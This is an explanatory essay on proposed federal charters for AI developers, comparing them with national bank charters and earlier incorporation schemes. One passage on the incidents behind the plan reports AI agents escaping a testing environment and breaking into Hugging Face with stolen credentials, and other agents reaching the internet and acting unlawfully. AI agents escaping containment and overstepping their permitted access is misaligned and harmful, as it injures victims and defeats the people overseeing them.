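# Federal Charters for AI Developers, Modeled on National Bank Charters

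## What a federal charter is and why it is proposed for AI

A federal charter is a grant from the United States government that creates a company, or permits it to operate, and states its powers and duties. Congress has provided such charters for banks, railroads, a satellite company and two large mortgage companies. Some of the duties are charter conditions, which the company must keep meeting to hold its charter. If it breaches one, the government may revoke the charter. In October 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, proposed requiring every AI company in the United States to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. The idea appeals to people worried about AI safety because a company that could lose its right to operate has more at stake than one facing a fine. It is less clear whether the threat would work in practice, but Americans can judge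 that from more than two centuries of experience with charters.

### How American companies come into being

Nearly every American company is created under state law. The founders file a short certificate of incorporation with a state official and pay a fee. They may give the purpose as any lawful business, and the official does not assess whether the business will benefit the public. The founders do not have to live or do business in the state they choose, but its law will govern relations among the company's directors, managers and shareholders wherever the company has its offices. Most large companies choose Delaware. *Progressive Era Conceptions of the Corporation* (Hutchison, 2017) cites a state report for 2013 showing that more than half of publicly traded American corporations and nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 were incorporated there.

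Legislatures used to grant incorporation as a favor, one company at a time. A special act named the company, its business (such as a bridge or canal) and its powers, and legislators expected some public benefit in exchange. By the 1830s many Americans saw special charters as a source of privilege and monopoly, and over the rest of the century nearly every state replaced them with general laws that let anyone incorporate. The reform ended much of the favoritism, but it also meant that governments no longer bargained with a company before it existed.

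States then began to compete for the fees. New Jersey rewrote its corporation law in the 1890s to suit the lawyers assembling national combinations, and about half of the industrial consolidations of 1895 to 1904 incorporated there. In 1907 Peter Grosscup, a federal judge, described the process as "Put your nickel in the slot and take out a charter." New Jersey's revenue from corporation taxes rose from under $1 million in 1895 to nearly $3 million in 1905.

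### Incorporation, licence and bank charter

Incorporation creates a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue, and whose shareholders are not liable for its debts. A licence only permits an existing person or company to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as practicing medicine. It gives the state regulatory power because it can be revoked. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) observes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that once a profession requires registration, the state can penalize bad practice by taking away privileges.

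The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, grants national bank charters. A charter both creates the bank as a corporation and permits it to carry on banking. It also places the bank under the supervision of officials who can demand information at any time and who judge whether the bank is sound, in addition to checking its compliance with written rules.

An AI charter modeled on a bank charter would be, in substance, a licence with supervision. The leading developers are already state corporations, so the federal government would not need to create them, though Congress could require them to reincorporate or could add a federal charter to the state one. The choice would matter if the charter were revoked, because a company that loses its corporate existence has to wind up its affairs, while one that loses only its licence still has its staff, data centers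 and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

For most other purposes, whether the instrument is called a licence or a charter matters less than it seems. Hutchison treats compulsory licensing and federal incorporation as one movement, since a licence that dictates how a company must organize itself has much the same effect as a charter. Some campaigners meant licensing to lead to federal incorporation. A supporter's *Memo on and Analysis of O'Mahoney-Borah Bill* (1937) called licensing the preliminary step to federal incorporation of all interstate business.

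### What state law asks of OpenAI and Anthropic

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, run their businesses through Delaware public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. A trust with a safety mission can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board of OpenAI's operating company.

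OpenAI, which began as a charity, had first planned to end that nonprofit control by transferring its charitable obligations to a separate foundation and continuing as an ordinary business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, objected. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, the settlement of October 2025 left the Foundation with about a quarter of the shares and the power to name and remove directors. The settlement also kept a safety committee that can halt new AI systems it finds dangerous, and it entitles both states to advance notice of significant governance changes.

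These terms look much like charter conditions, and state officials obtained them without any new statute. But they had a basis to intervene because of OpenAI's history as a charity, and they would not have that basis with a developer that began as an ordinary business. A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general told the Inquirer that such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals.

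Critics doubt that the rest of the structure secures much. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter published before OpenAI's restructuring, gives the fullest statement of this doubt. "Amoral drift" is a phrase from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the way market pressure wears down a company's social commitments. Delaware courts do not second-guess a board that balances profit against public benefit with care and without a conflict of interest, and the people whom the company might harm cannot sue over that balance. Anthropic's trust has a similar gap. According to the company's own lawyers, only the company and long-standing groups of its stockholders may sue the trustees. Stockholders are unlikely to sue trustees for approving an unsafe but profitable strategy, though they might well sue trustees who cost them money.

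The chapter's other argument is about who holds power inside such firms. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do. Within days, large numbers of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest backer. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. The formal structure had put safety-minded directors in charge, but people with a stake in future profits overrode them.

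Ofer Eldar of UC Berkeley and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that Anthropic's design does narrow its choices, citing its clash with the Pentagon over the terms of defense work. They see OpenAI's design as looser, because its board can defend a lucrative contract as income for the Foundation's philanthropy. Even on this view, a developer is held to its safety mission mostly by its own board. State attorneys general do oversee OpenAI, but their authority comes from charity law and from the terms they negotiated with that one company. A federal charter modeled on bank charters would give every developer a public supervisor, whether or not a charity controls it.

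### Earlier attempts to charter big business

In September 1787, James Madison moved that the Constitutional Convention give Congress the power to grant charters of incorporation where the national interest required them and the states could not do the job. The Convention refused for fear of national monopolies. Congress later chartered particular companies anyway, and the Supreme Court upheld its power to do so in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), but the states continued to charter ordinary businesses.

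The great mergers at the end of the nineteenth century revived the question. *Much Ado About Nothing*, a chapter of *The Speculation Economy*, counts at least sixty-two unsuccessful bills for federal incorporation or licensing that members of Congress introduced between 1900 and 1914. Theodore Roosevelt's administration came closest with the Hepburn bill of 1908. The bill would have let corporations clear their mergers in advance, without the risk of prosecution under the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, if they registered with a federal Bureau of Corporations and disclosed their finances to it.

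The coalition behind the bill broke up within weeks. Small manufacturers would not accept its exemption of labor unions from antitrust law. Opponents of the trusts thought it too lenient toward large corporations, and the lawyers from J.P. Morgan's circle who had helped draft it disliked the control Roosevelt had since added. The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected the bill in January 1909, arguing that a president should not have the power to excuse favored companies from the law. That fear had some basis, because the Bureau already had informal agreements under which friendly corporations opened their books and received a private warning instead of a prosecution. Hutchison suspects that formal licences would have been used in the same way, to protect "good" trusts and put pressure on "bad" ones.

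William Howard Taft (1910), in *Message Regarding Economic Legislation*, asked Congress to offer voluntary federal incorporation to companies in interstate trade. In return for protection from interference by the states, a company would issue stock only for cash or property at a fair valuation, file full reports with the government, and hold no stock in other corporations without approval. Taft insisted that the Sherman Act would still apply, but Hutchison reads the resulting bills as a way to protect companies from both state and federal antitrust law. The bills stalled over a clause, demanded by progressive Republicans with Democratic support, that would have let the government revoke a charter when a corporation acted against the public interest. The bills' business supporters rejected the clause because they wanted charters for the legal certainty.

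That quarrel matters for AI because a charter's value as a safety measure depends on the power to revoke it. Hutchison attributes the whole movement's failure to a similar disagreement. Some supporters wanted federal charters to restrain large companies, others wanted to protect those companies, and no single bill could do both. Hardly anyone defended state corporation law on principle. Narrower laws also reduced the demand for federal charters. A 1909 corporation tax required companies to report their finances to the government, and 1914 brought the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission. The more modest AI bills before Congress could likewise reduce the demand for an AI charter.

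Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming revived licensing during the Depression with a new legal argument. In a letter to Franklin Roosevelt, O'Mahoney (1937) reasoned that a charter is a contract, so a government that grants the privilege of doing business as a corporation may ask for something in exchange, in this case decent treatment of workers, investors and consumers. Senator William Borah of Idaho wrote a harsher bill in the same month. His *Corporation Licensing Act of 1937* would have required most corporations in interstate commerce to get a licence from the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission could have revoked the licence, after a hearing, for any breach of the act or the Commission's rules. It would have had to revoke the licence after a single final federal court judgment, civil or criminal, that the company had violated antitrust law.

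The two senators then worked together on a bill for corporations with more than $100,000 in gross assets. Its conditions included equal pay for women and a ban on workers under sixteen. The idea had influential supporters in government. Douglas (1938), the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, advised the president in a memorandum, *Federal Licensing Act for Corporations*, that licensing or incorporation of large, widely held companies was desirable. Business strongly opposed the bill. Comstock (1938), writing to O'Mahoney for the Merchants' Association of New York, reported members' alarm at a government body with "life and death powers over business". Roosevelt gave up the bill in 1938 and settled for a committee of inquiry, and the war and the prosperity after it ended the campaign.

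Scandals over foreign bribery and illegal campaign contributions revived interest in federal incorporation again in the 1970s. In *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976), the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, with Mark Green and Joel Seligman, proposed it for all major industrial, retail and transportation firms. Each director would be responsible for a particular concern, such as employee welfare or the environment. Congress held hearings in 1976 and 1977 but passed no legislation. Hutchison attributes the failure to the plan's broad scope and to its promise to serve shareholders while adding many duties to everyone else at shareholders' expense.

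### The Accountable Capitalism Act

The most developed recent scheme is Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2018), which would require every large company to obtain a federal charter in addition to its state one. The version she reintroduced in December 2024 (Warren, 2024) applies to companies with more than $1 billion in yearly gross receipts. A new Office of United States Corporations in the Department of Commerce would grant the charters, and a company that failed to obtain one would lose its status as a corporation under federal law.

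Directors of a chartered company would have to seek a general public benefit and weigh the interests of workers, customers, communities and the environment as well as those of shareholders. Employees would elect at least two-fifths of the board. Political spending above $10,000 on a single candidate would need approval from three-quarters of the shareholders and three-quarters of the directors. Only the company or shareholders with a sufficient stake could sue to enforce the broad duty to the public, and a director would satisfy it by acting in good faith, with adequate information and no conflict of interest. Critics find the same weakness in Delaware's version of the duty.

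The attorney general of any state where a company does business may petition the Office to revoke the company's charter, and the company has 180 days to reply. The director may grant the petition, with the approval of the Secretary of Commerce, after considering whether the company has engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused significant harm and has failed to deal with the causes. A court may review the decision, which takes effect a year later. The process is therefore slow and depends on several political officials, and a company could greatly improve its chances of keeping its charter by dismissing the executives responsible. The bill contains no plan for winding up a company that loses its charter or for transferring its business.

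Neither version came to a vote. The reintroduced bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended less than a month later. According to the American Booksellers Association, the economist Jeffrey Miron objected that heavier burdens would drive companies to locate abroad and put their employees out of work.

No general scheme for federal charters has ever become law, but Congress has chartered companies in particular industries since 1791, and those charters can be judged by how they worked. Congress grants some charters itself by special act, and agencies grant others under a general law. The conditions range from requirements precise enough for an official to measure to little more than statements of public purpose. Someone has to check that the company meets them, and may or may not have the power to inspect its books. If the company breaks them, the government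 has to decide whether it can really revoke the charter, and what would then happen to the business and the people who depend on it.

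## The National AI Charter Act framework of 2026

Pramila Jayapal released her plan, titled the National AI Charter Act, on October 1, 2026. She represents Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters, and sits on the House Judiciary Committee. In 2021 that committee approved her bipartisan bill to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. The charter plan extends that idea to AI and adds safety rules.

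The National AI Charter Act is still a legislative framework, which Rep. Pramila Jayapal has not introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Jayapal herself refers to "this bill", and some headlines also call it a bill, including Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* (2026). Members of Congress can cosponsor only an introduced bill, so the plan has no formal cosponsors, and no committee has a text to debate. Jayapal was due to discuss the plan at a conference in Washington on December 1. Three days later, Saxena (2026) still described it as a framework in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. Any bill she introduced now would lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so it is more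 realistic to expect one in the next Congress.

### The incidents behind the plan

In July 2026 Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week OpenAI admitted that its own AI agents were responsible. The agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken in with stolen credentials. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that some of their agents had also reached the open internet and acted unlawfully. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) describes these incidents and announces a letter to Congress from 26 state attorneys general of both parties. The attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing, a government-led response to incidents with public findings, and safety officials who are not constrained by the pursuit of profit. They also wanted states to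 keep their power to oversee the industry.

President Trump chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, two days before Jayapal released her framework, AI executives signed an accord at the White House to police themselves, which Trump described as "morally" binding. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, dismissed the accord, comparing it to the promises social media companies made a decade earlier, and urged Congress to legislate as it had for railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Neither Khan nor the attorneys general proposed charters. Members of Congress have offered several alternatives, which range from a formal ban on superintelligence to a system of self-regulation similar to the one for banks, according to Dayen (2026) in *Organized Money*, a podcast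 on which Jayapal discussed her plan. So people who want much lighter rules than Jayapal does also cite banking as their model.

### Who would need a charter and who would grant it

An AI company worth $1 billion or more would have to get its charter from Congress, and a new agency, the National AI Charter Authority, would charter all the others. The Authority would also oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Charter fees would fund the Authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. Every charter would need new approval after ten years.

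In *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, an announcement from Jayapal's office, Swenson (2026) traces the framework's round-the-clock federal oversight, strict safety mandates and structural separation of businesses to national bank charters. Testing models before release follows the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. Funding by fees also has a banking precedent, since the OCC funds itself with fees from the banks it supervises.

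Two other features, approval by the legislature and a fixed term, do not come from modern banking. The OCC decides on national bank charters without a vote in Congress, and those charters do not expire. These features more closely resemble the special acts by which states created companies before the 1830s and the charters of the two Banks of the United States. The charter requirement is also stricter than in banking in one respect, because a bank may choose a state charter instead of a federal one. The Heritage Foundation has proposed an AI charter that would be similarly optional.

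Swenson writes that federal, state and local laws would still apply under a charter, and that prosecutors could still enforce them against companies and their executives. Conduct that is already illegal would also become a charter violation. This fits what the attorneys general asked for, though a company could face both a state lawsuit and a charter proceeding over the same act.

### The safety duties

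According to Broadband Breakfast, the law would require chartered companies to look for and prevent systemic risks and dangers to the public. Each company would appoint an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and a technical safety specialist would hold one board seat. Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company is meeting its safety and compliance duties. Similarly, bank officers and directors attest to the quarterly financial reports their banks send to regulators.

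The certificate gives a particular executive a strong reason to find out what is happening inside the company before signing. It is less useful against honest mistakes, because perjury requires a person to state something they do not believe. An executive who sincerely thinks a dangerous model is safe commits no crime by certifying it.

High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release. Government officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing them once they were in use. Jayapal bases this part on nuclear and weapons testing, and the Hugging Face attack shows why she would want the facilities isolated. But a rule about release would not have prevented that attack, because the agents escaped from a test. The general duty to prevent harm might give the Authority grounds to act in such a case, but a clear rule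 on models that a company is still testing or using internally would be safer. A discussion draft from another House Democrat, Lori Trahan, would require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk in internal as well as external deployment, according to her office's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*.

Companies would also have to maintain the means to shut their systems down in an emergency, and a federal safety inspector could directly order a shutdown. The nearest parallel is again the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a reactor to stop operating at once. Officials would probably use this power more readily than revocation because it need not put the company out of business. However, it works only for models that run on computers the company controls. A developer that has published its model weights cannot switch off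 other people's copies, so a strict version of the rule would prevent American companies from publishing the weights of any covered system.

The framework would ban some models outright. In an op-ed for The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal lists those that could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. The last category is far too broad as she states it, because any model that can write a business letter can also write a fraudulent one. Regulators would have to decide how much help to criminals is too much.

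The op-ed opens with a different kind of harm, the death of a 19-year-old student named Sam. By Jayapal's account, he asked ChatGPT how to use drugs responsibly and died after it gave him false medical information. His mother testified at a hearing Jayapal hosted. The charter would accordingly forbid chatbots that build emotional dependence in children, promote eating disorders or enable suicidal thoughts. Officials could enforce these consumer protection rules by looking at what a product does to its users, but they would have to judge the danger of losing control over a model before anyone had been hurt.

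### Separation, labor, privacy, copyright and tax

Much of the framework deals with industry structure. A company could own AI infrastructure, such as chips and cloud computing, or AI systems, but not both. A company with an AI charter could not also run a search engine or a social network, and it could not own a bank, a retailer, a drug maker or a business in certain other industries. The framework would also prohibit interlocking boards, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals. A company that used its market dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users could face an order to separate its businesses.

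Saxena's headline compares this with the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial banks from investment banks until Congress repealed its main provisions in 1999. Under the framework, Amazon would have to give up either renting out computing power or developing its own Nova models. Google would have to separate its models from its search and cloud businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic look less exposed, but companies that supply their computing power also own shares in them, and the ban on cross-equity stakes might cover those holdings.

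Jayapal's framework would also require companies to recognize unions, bargain with them, and give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Labor would have a smaller share of the board than under Elizabeth Warren's bill, which would let employees elect two-fifths of directors. AI companies could not use copyrighted works, trade secrets or personal likenesses without authorization. The framework would ban commercial surveillance and the use of surveillance to set individual prices, and would not let AI deny or delay anyone's healthcare, housing or public benefits. A Monopoly Data Tax would take back what technology companies have earned from personal data and pay it out to all Americans. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data and on surveillance data as standalone options, and Congress could pass either without creating a charter.

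Jayapal would resist dividing her plan this way. In her view, the risks of AI are connected because they all arise from the way the market is organized, business models that depend on surveillance, and the pursuit of profit. She has a point about profit, which critics also expect to weaken the safety commitments of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the structural rules could undermine the safety rules. If separation produced more independent developers, each might feel more pressure to release a model before its rivals. Employees would not always side with caution either. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the staff played the largest part in forcing his return.

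### The case for the plan and the objections to it

Jayapal mainly argues that harm from AI can spread too fast for regulators to stop it afterward, and that fines don't repair the damage or deter the next offense. A charter would make safety a condition of entering and staying in the industry. Companies that refuse the terms, break them or endanger the public would "get shut down", in Swenson's words, and executives could face criminal penalties for reckless or repeated offenses.

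Swenson also defends the plan's breadth as political strategy. She argues that because Congress has handled privacy, children's safety, workers' rights and market concentration as separate issues, lobbyists have been able to divide the victims of large technology companies and stall one bill at a time. The history of federal incorporation suggests instead that breadth makes a plan harder to pass. Hutchison blames the failure of Ralph Nader's plan in the 1970s partly on its broad scope, and each new duty in Jayapal's framework likewise gives some industry a reason to oppose it. Publishers and unions might support the charter for its copyright and labor provisions, but those provisions would lose the votes of members who care only about safety.

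The charter's breadth also makes the penalties harder to apply. Swenson promises "serious, mandatory consequences" for charter violations. If that meant closure for any breach, the Authority would have to shut a company down over a copyright dispute or a failure to bargain with a union. Officials would be reluctant to do so, and if they plainly will not close companies over small breaches, the threat may be less effective at deterring large ones. A bill would therefore need graduated penalties, with closure reserved for the gravest safety breaches. Even then, it is uncertain whether a government would close a leading developer.

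Some writers on the left, who share Jayapal's suspicion of large technology companies, ask why a new law is necessary. Two weeks before she released the framework, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, urged Democrats to use existing laws, and Dayen asked Jayapal much the same question on the podcast. She answered that the charter would strengthen those laws by confirming that they apply to AI, instead of leaving judges to decide case by case. This is a fair answer where the law is unclear, but it does not help if an agency will not act, since the same administration would appoint the Authority's leaders.

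Industry groups have attacked milder bills for reasons that would apply even more to this one. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the audits in a bipartisan bill because they could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under Jayapal's plan, developers would hand over the systems themselves. Whoever ran the government testing facilities would at least have access to some of the most valuable files in the world. The usual answer is that regulators already see the confidential records of banks and drug companies, and that the public could reasonably pay for tight security at a few federal sites.

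### What counts as an AI company

The framework does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast points out, and nearly everything in it depends on the definition. Swenson writes that a charter "would be required to operate AI". Taken literally, that would require a charter for a hospital that runs a diagnostic model or a shop with a chatbot on its website.

A bill Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 would require AI companies to surrender half their stock to a public fund, and its loose definition of an AI business brings in a wide range of companies. According to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, the bill applies to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI businesses. It counts data centers and computing infrastructure as AI businesses. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone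 1000 a month* (2026) names Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies it would cover. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) also objects to the size of the category, and adds that companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest. Jayapal's plan would require a similar separation, which is difficult because some products, such as a search engine that answers questions with a language model, belong to both categories.

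The best reply is that a framework comes before legislative drafting, and that usable definitions already exist. Trahan's draft applies its main duties to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. California's 2025 law on frontier AI combines the same revenue figure with a measure of the computing power used to train a model, so a company with high revenue but no powerful model is not covered. Banking law also defines a bank by what it does, chiefly taking deposits and lending, but such definitions need updating. In the 1980s, companies avoided federal rules on bank ownership by setting up "nonbank banks" that took deposits or made commercial loans but did not do both, and Congress had to rewrite the definition in 1987. A definition of frontier AI would probably need revision more often.

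### The $1 billion line

A company's value is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Investors have valued hundreds of AI start-ups at more than $1 billion, and most of them build products on models that other companies trained. A legal research service or a maker of sales software would need an act of Congress even though it poses no risk of catastrophe. A fall in the stock market could also move a company from Congress to the Authority without any change in what it does, and the owners of a private company have some control over the price at which they sell shares.

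Jayapal could answer that the value threshold determines only who grants the charter. Smaller companies would also need one, and the duty to submit to federal testing depends on whether a system is high-risk. A threshold based on value can also cover companies that the revenue tests in the other bills would exclude. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, reached a reported value of $32 billion in 2025 without having sold a product.

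That defense does not address the burden on small companies. A start-up with ten employees would have to pay charter fees, hire a chief safety officer, find three outside directors and certify its compliance four times a year. Large technology companies can bear these fixed costs most easily, although Jayapal expects the charter to reduce their dominance and let responsible alternatives emerge. It would make more sense to reserve the full charter for companies that train the most capable models, regardless of what the companies are worth, and to require little more than registration from the others.

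### Votes in Congress on single companies

Congressional approval would have to take the form of a law. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress can alter people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A company would need a majority in the House, the president's signature and, in practice, sixty votes in the Senate. Recent Congresses have passed only a few hundred laws in two years, so a separate vote on every AI company worth $1 billion could take up much of Congress's time.

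Companies would lobby for their own charters and against their rivals'. Members of Congress could trade their votes for a data center in the district or for changes in how a chatbot answers political questions, neither of which has anything to do with safety. Such favoritism turned Americans against special charters in the 1830s. An agency can be partial too, but unlike Congress, it has to give reasons for refusing a charter, and the company can ask a court to review them.

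The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named or easily identified party without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three federal employees whom a House committee had accused of subversion. The Court has never settled whether the rule protects corporations, but in 2002 a federal appeals court used it to strike down a New York law that made the utility Consolidated Edison bear the costs of an outage at a nuclear plant. Congress may still burden a single company for a purpose other than punishment. The federal appeals court in Washington relied on that principle when it upheld a ban on Kaspersky software on government computers in 2018 and rejected TikTok's attainder claim in 2024.

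This rule is less of an obstacle to Jayapal's plan than it appears. A charter requirement for a whole industry does not single anyone out, and if Congress took no vote on a company, there would be no law to challenge. An act of Congress stripping one company of its charter for past misconduct would risk violating the rule. A bill could avoid this by leaving revocation to the Authority, after a hearing.

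The strongest reason to involve Congress is distrust of the executive branch. Khan told ABC that people should take the Federal Trade Commission's new investigation of AI companies "with a huge grain of salt", because the agency's chair had said that the president alone decides what it does. If a president could also direct the Charter Authority, he could reward friendly developers and close hostile ones. A vote in Congress would spread that power among more people and give the public some say over companies whose products may affect everyone.

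Congress could keep part of this check without the delay. The Authority could decide on every charter, with each decision taking effect unless both chambers voted to reject it within a fixed period. Congress used this method to close military bases in several rounds between 1988 and 2005, because members were unwilling to vote for closures one by one. The check would be weaker, since the president could veto the rejection.

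Delay would matter more at renewal. If a charter lapsed after ten years unless Congress acted, forty-one senators could close a company by preventing a vote. If the charter instead stayed in force until Congress acted, the deadline would put little pressure on the company. Congress has twice had to decide whether to renew a national bank's charter, and neither charter was renewed.

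## The First and Second Banks of the United States

Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, each for twenty years. Both were mostly privately owned, and both held the federal government's money and lent to it. Both asked Congress to renew their charters, and neither succeeded, although the First Bank was well run and the Second won majorities in the House and Senate.

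Alexander Hamilton, the first Secretary of the Treasury, proposed the First Bank. James Madison had tried and failed in 1787 to give Congress a general power to grant charters, and he and Thomas Jefferson now argued to President Washington that Congress could not charter a bank. As Cowen recounts in *The First Bank of the United States*, Hamilton replied that Congress also has powers implied by the ones the Constitution lists, and Washington signed the bill.

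### The terms of the two charters

| | First Bank | Second Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 million | $35 million |
| Federal share of the capital | Up to $2 million | $7 million |
| Directors the president appointed | None of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Largest loan to the federal government without a new law | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Payment for the charter | None | $1.5 million |
| Expiry | March 4, 1811 | March 3, 1836 |
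| Procedure for revocation | None | Suit in federal court |

Congress' *Act to incorporate the subscribers to the Bank of the United States* (1791) required the government to accept the First Bank's notes for taxes and all other payments, and promised that Congress would charter no rival while the Bank existed. Congress' 1816 act of the same title repeated these terms for the Second Bank, except that Congress could still charter banks in the District of Columbia. It also promised the Second Bank the government's deposits unless the Secretary of the Treasury ordered otherwise. In return, the Bank had to move public funds around the country free of charge.

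Most of the charter conditions were narrow enough for an official to check from the bank's books. Neither bank could charge more than 6 percent interest, buy government debt or trade in ordinary goods. Each charter limited the bank's debts, and if the bank exceeded the limit, its directors were personally liable unless they had been absent or had dissented. The Treasury could demand a statement of accounts as often as weekly but could not inspect private customers' accounts.

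The penalties mostly fell on individuals. If a bank traded illegally, the people who had given the orders lost three times the value of the goods, and half of that went to the informer. The Second Bank also owed 12 percent interest to anyone whose notes it failed to redeem on demand. The government could therefore punish an ordinary breach without threatening the charter. An AI charter could similarly include fines for executives who release an untested model and rewards for employees who report them.

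### *McCulloch v. Maryland*

In 1818 Maryland taxed all banks that its legislature had not chartered. James McCulloch, the cashier of the Second Bank's Baltimore branch, refused to pay. Daniel Webster argued his case before the Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously for the Bank in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819).

The Supreme Court first had to decide whether Congress could create the Bank. Chief Justice John Marshall conceded that the Constitution lists no power to create a corporation. But unlike the Articles of Confederation, which limited Congress to the powers they expressly granted, the Constitution does not rule out implied powers. It lets Congress tax, borrow, regulate commerce and raise armies, and a government with those duties needs some choice about how to carry them out. Marshall reasoned that governments create corporations only to achieve some other end, so a charter is one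 of the means open to them.

Maryland objected that the Constitution allows Congress to pass only "necessary" laws, and that the government could manage without a bank. Marshall took "necessary" to mean useful and suited to a legitimate purpose, pointing out that the Constitution uses "absolutely necessary" for a stricter standard. He left it to Congress to judge how necessary a particular measure was.

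*McCulloch v. Maryland* held that the state could not tax the Bank's operations, because federal law is supreme over state law and "the power to tax involves the power to destroy". Voters can normally protect themselves against ruinous taxes by removing the legislators who impose them, but Maryland's legislators answered only to Marylanders, while the Bank served the whole country. The state could still tax the Bank's land, and the shares that Maryland citizens owned, on the same terms as other property.

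The decision lets Congress charter any company that is a suitable means of exercising one of its listed powers. The Court later upheld federal charters for railroad and bridge companies under Congress's power over interstate commerce, which would almost certainly cover AI developers that sell throughout the country.

The Bank was protected from the states because it did the government's work. In *Osborn v. Bank of the United States* (1824), Marshall accepted that a state could tax a purely private corporation that pursued its own business. A federal charter would not by itself free an AI developer from state taxes or safety laws, so Congress would have to say whether it meant to displace them. Pramila Jayapal's framework would leave them in force.

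### The vote of 1811

The First Bank was cautious and made only moderate profits. It opened eight branches outside Philadelphia and handled the government's payments for the Louisiana Purchase efficiently. By the end of 1795 it had lent the government more than $6 million, and its directors wanted some of the money back. The Treasury raised the cash by selling its shares in the Bank, and by 1802 it had sold them all. The government therefore had no stake in the Bank's profits when the charter came up for renewal.

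Congress took up renewal of the charter in 1808, three years before it expired. Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin recommended renewal, and Madison, by then president, also supported it. According to Cowen, Madison thought precedent had settled the constitutional question, while the ABA Banking Journal (2024) attributes his change of mind to how well the Bank had worked. The House defeated the bill 65 to 64 in January 1811. The Senate split 17 to 17 in February, and Vice President George Clinton, an enemy of both Madison and Gallatin, cast the deciding vote against it.

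Opponents complained that foreigners owned three-quarters of the stock and controlled the Bank, although foreign stockholders could not vote for directors. State banks saw the Bank as a competitor. Many members of Congress still believed the charter was unconstitutional. Cowen concludes that the outcome had "precious little to do with banking". If so, the Bank could not have saved its charter by behaving better, which is a serious weakness in using renewal to enforce conditions.

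Party politics could already decide whether a bank kept its charter. According to Econlib's *Bank Controversies*, Pennsylvania's legislature repealed the Bank of North America's charter after a change of parties in 1785 and restored it after another in 1787.

In 1812, Congress declared war on Britain without providing any money to pay for it. The government soon needed a lender, but Congress had refused to renew the First Bank's charter. The ABA Banking Journal, a bankers' magazine, ranks that refusal among the most irresponsible acts in the history of Congress, though the war would have been expensive even with the bank. By early 1815, the country was heavily in debt and its economy was in a slump, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Second Bank of the United States*. Congress chartered a larger bank in 1816.

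### The Bank War

Nicholas Biddle, the Second Bank's president, applied for renewal in January 1832, four years before its charter expired. Henry Clay, a senator who was running for president against Andrew Jackson, encouraged the application so that Jackson would have to sign or veto the renewal just before the election. Both houses used their leverage to raise the price of the charter, and passed a bill under which the Bank would have paid $3 million for another fifteen years, twice what it had paid for the first twenty.

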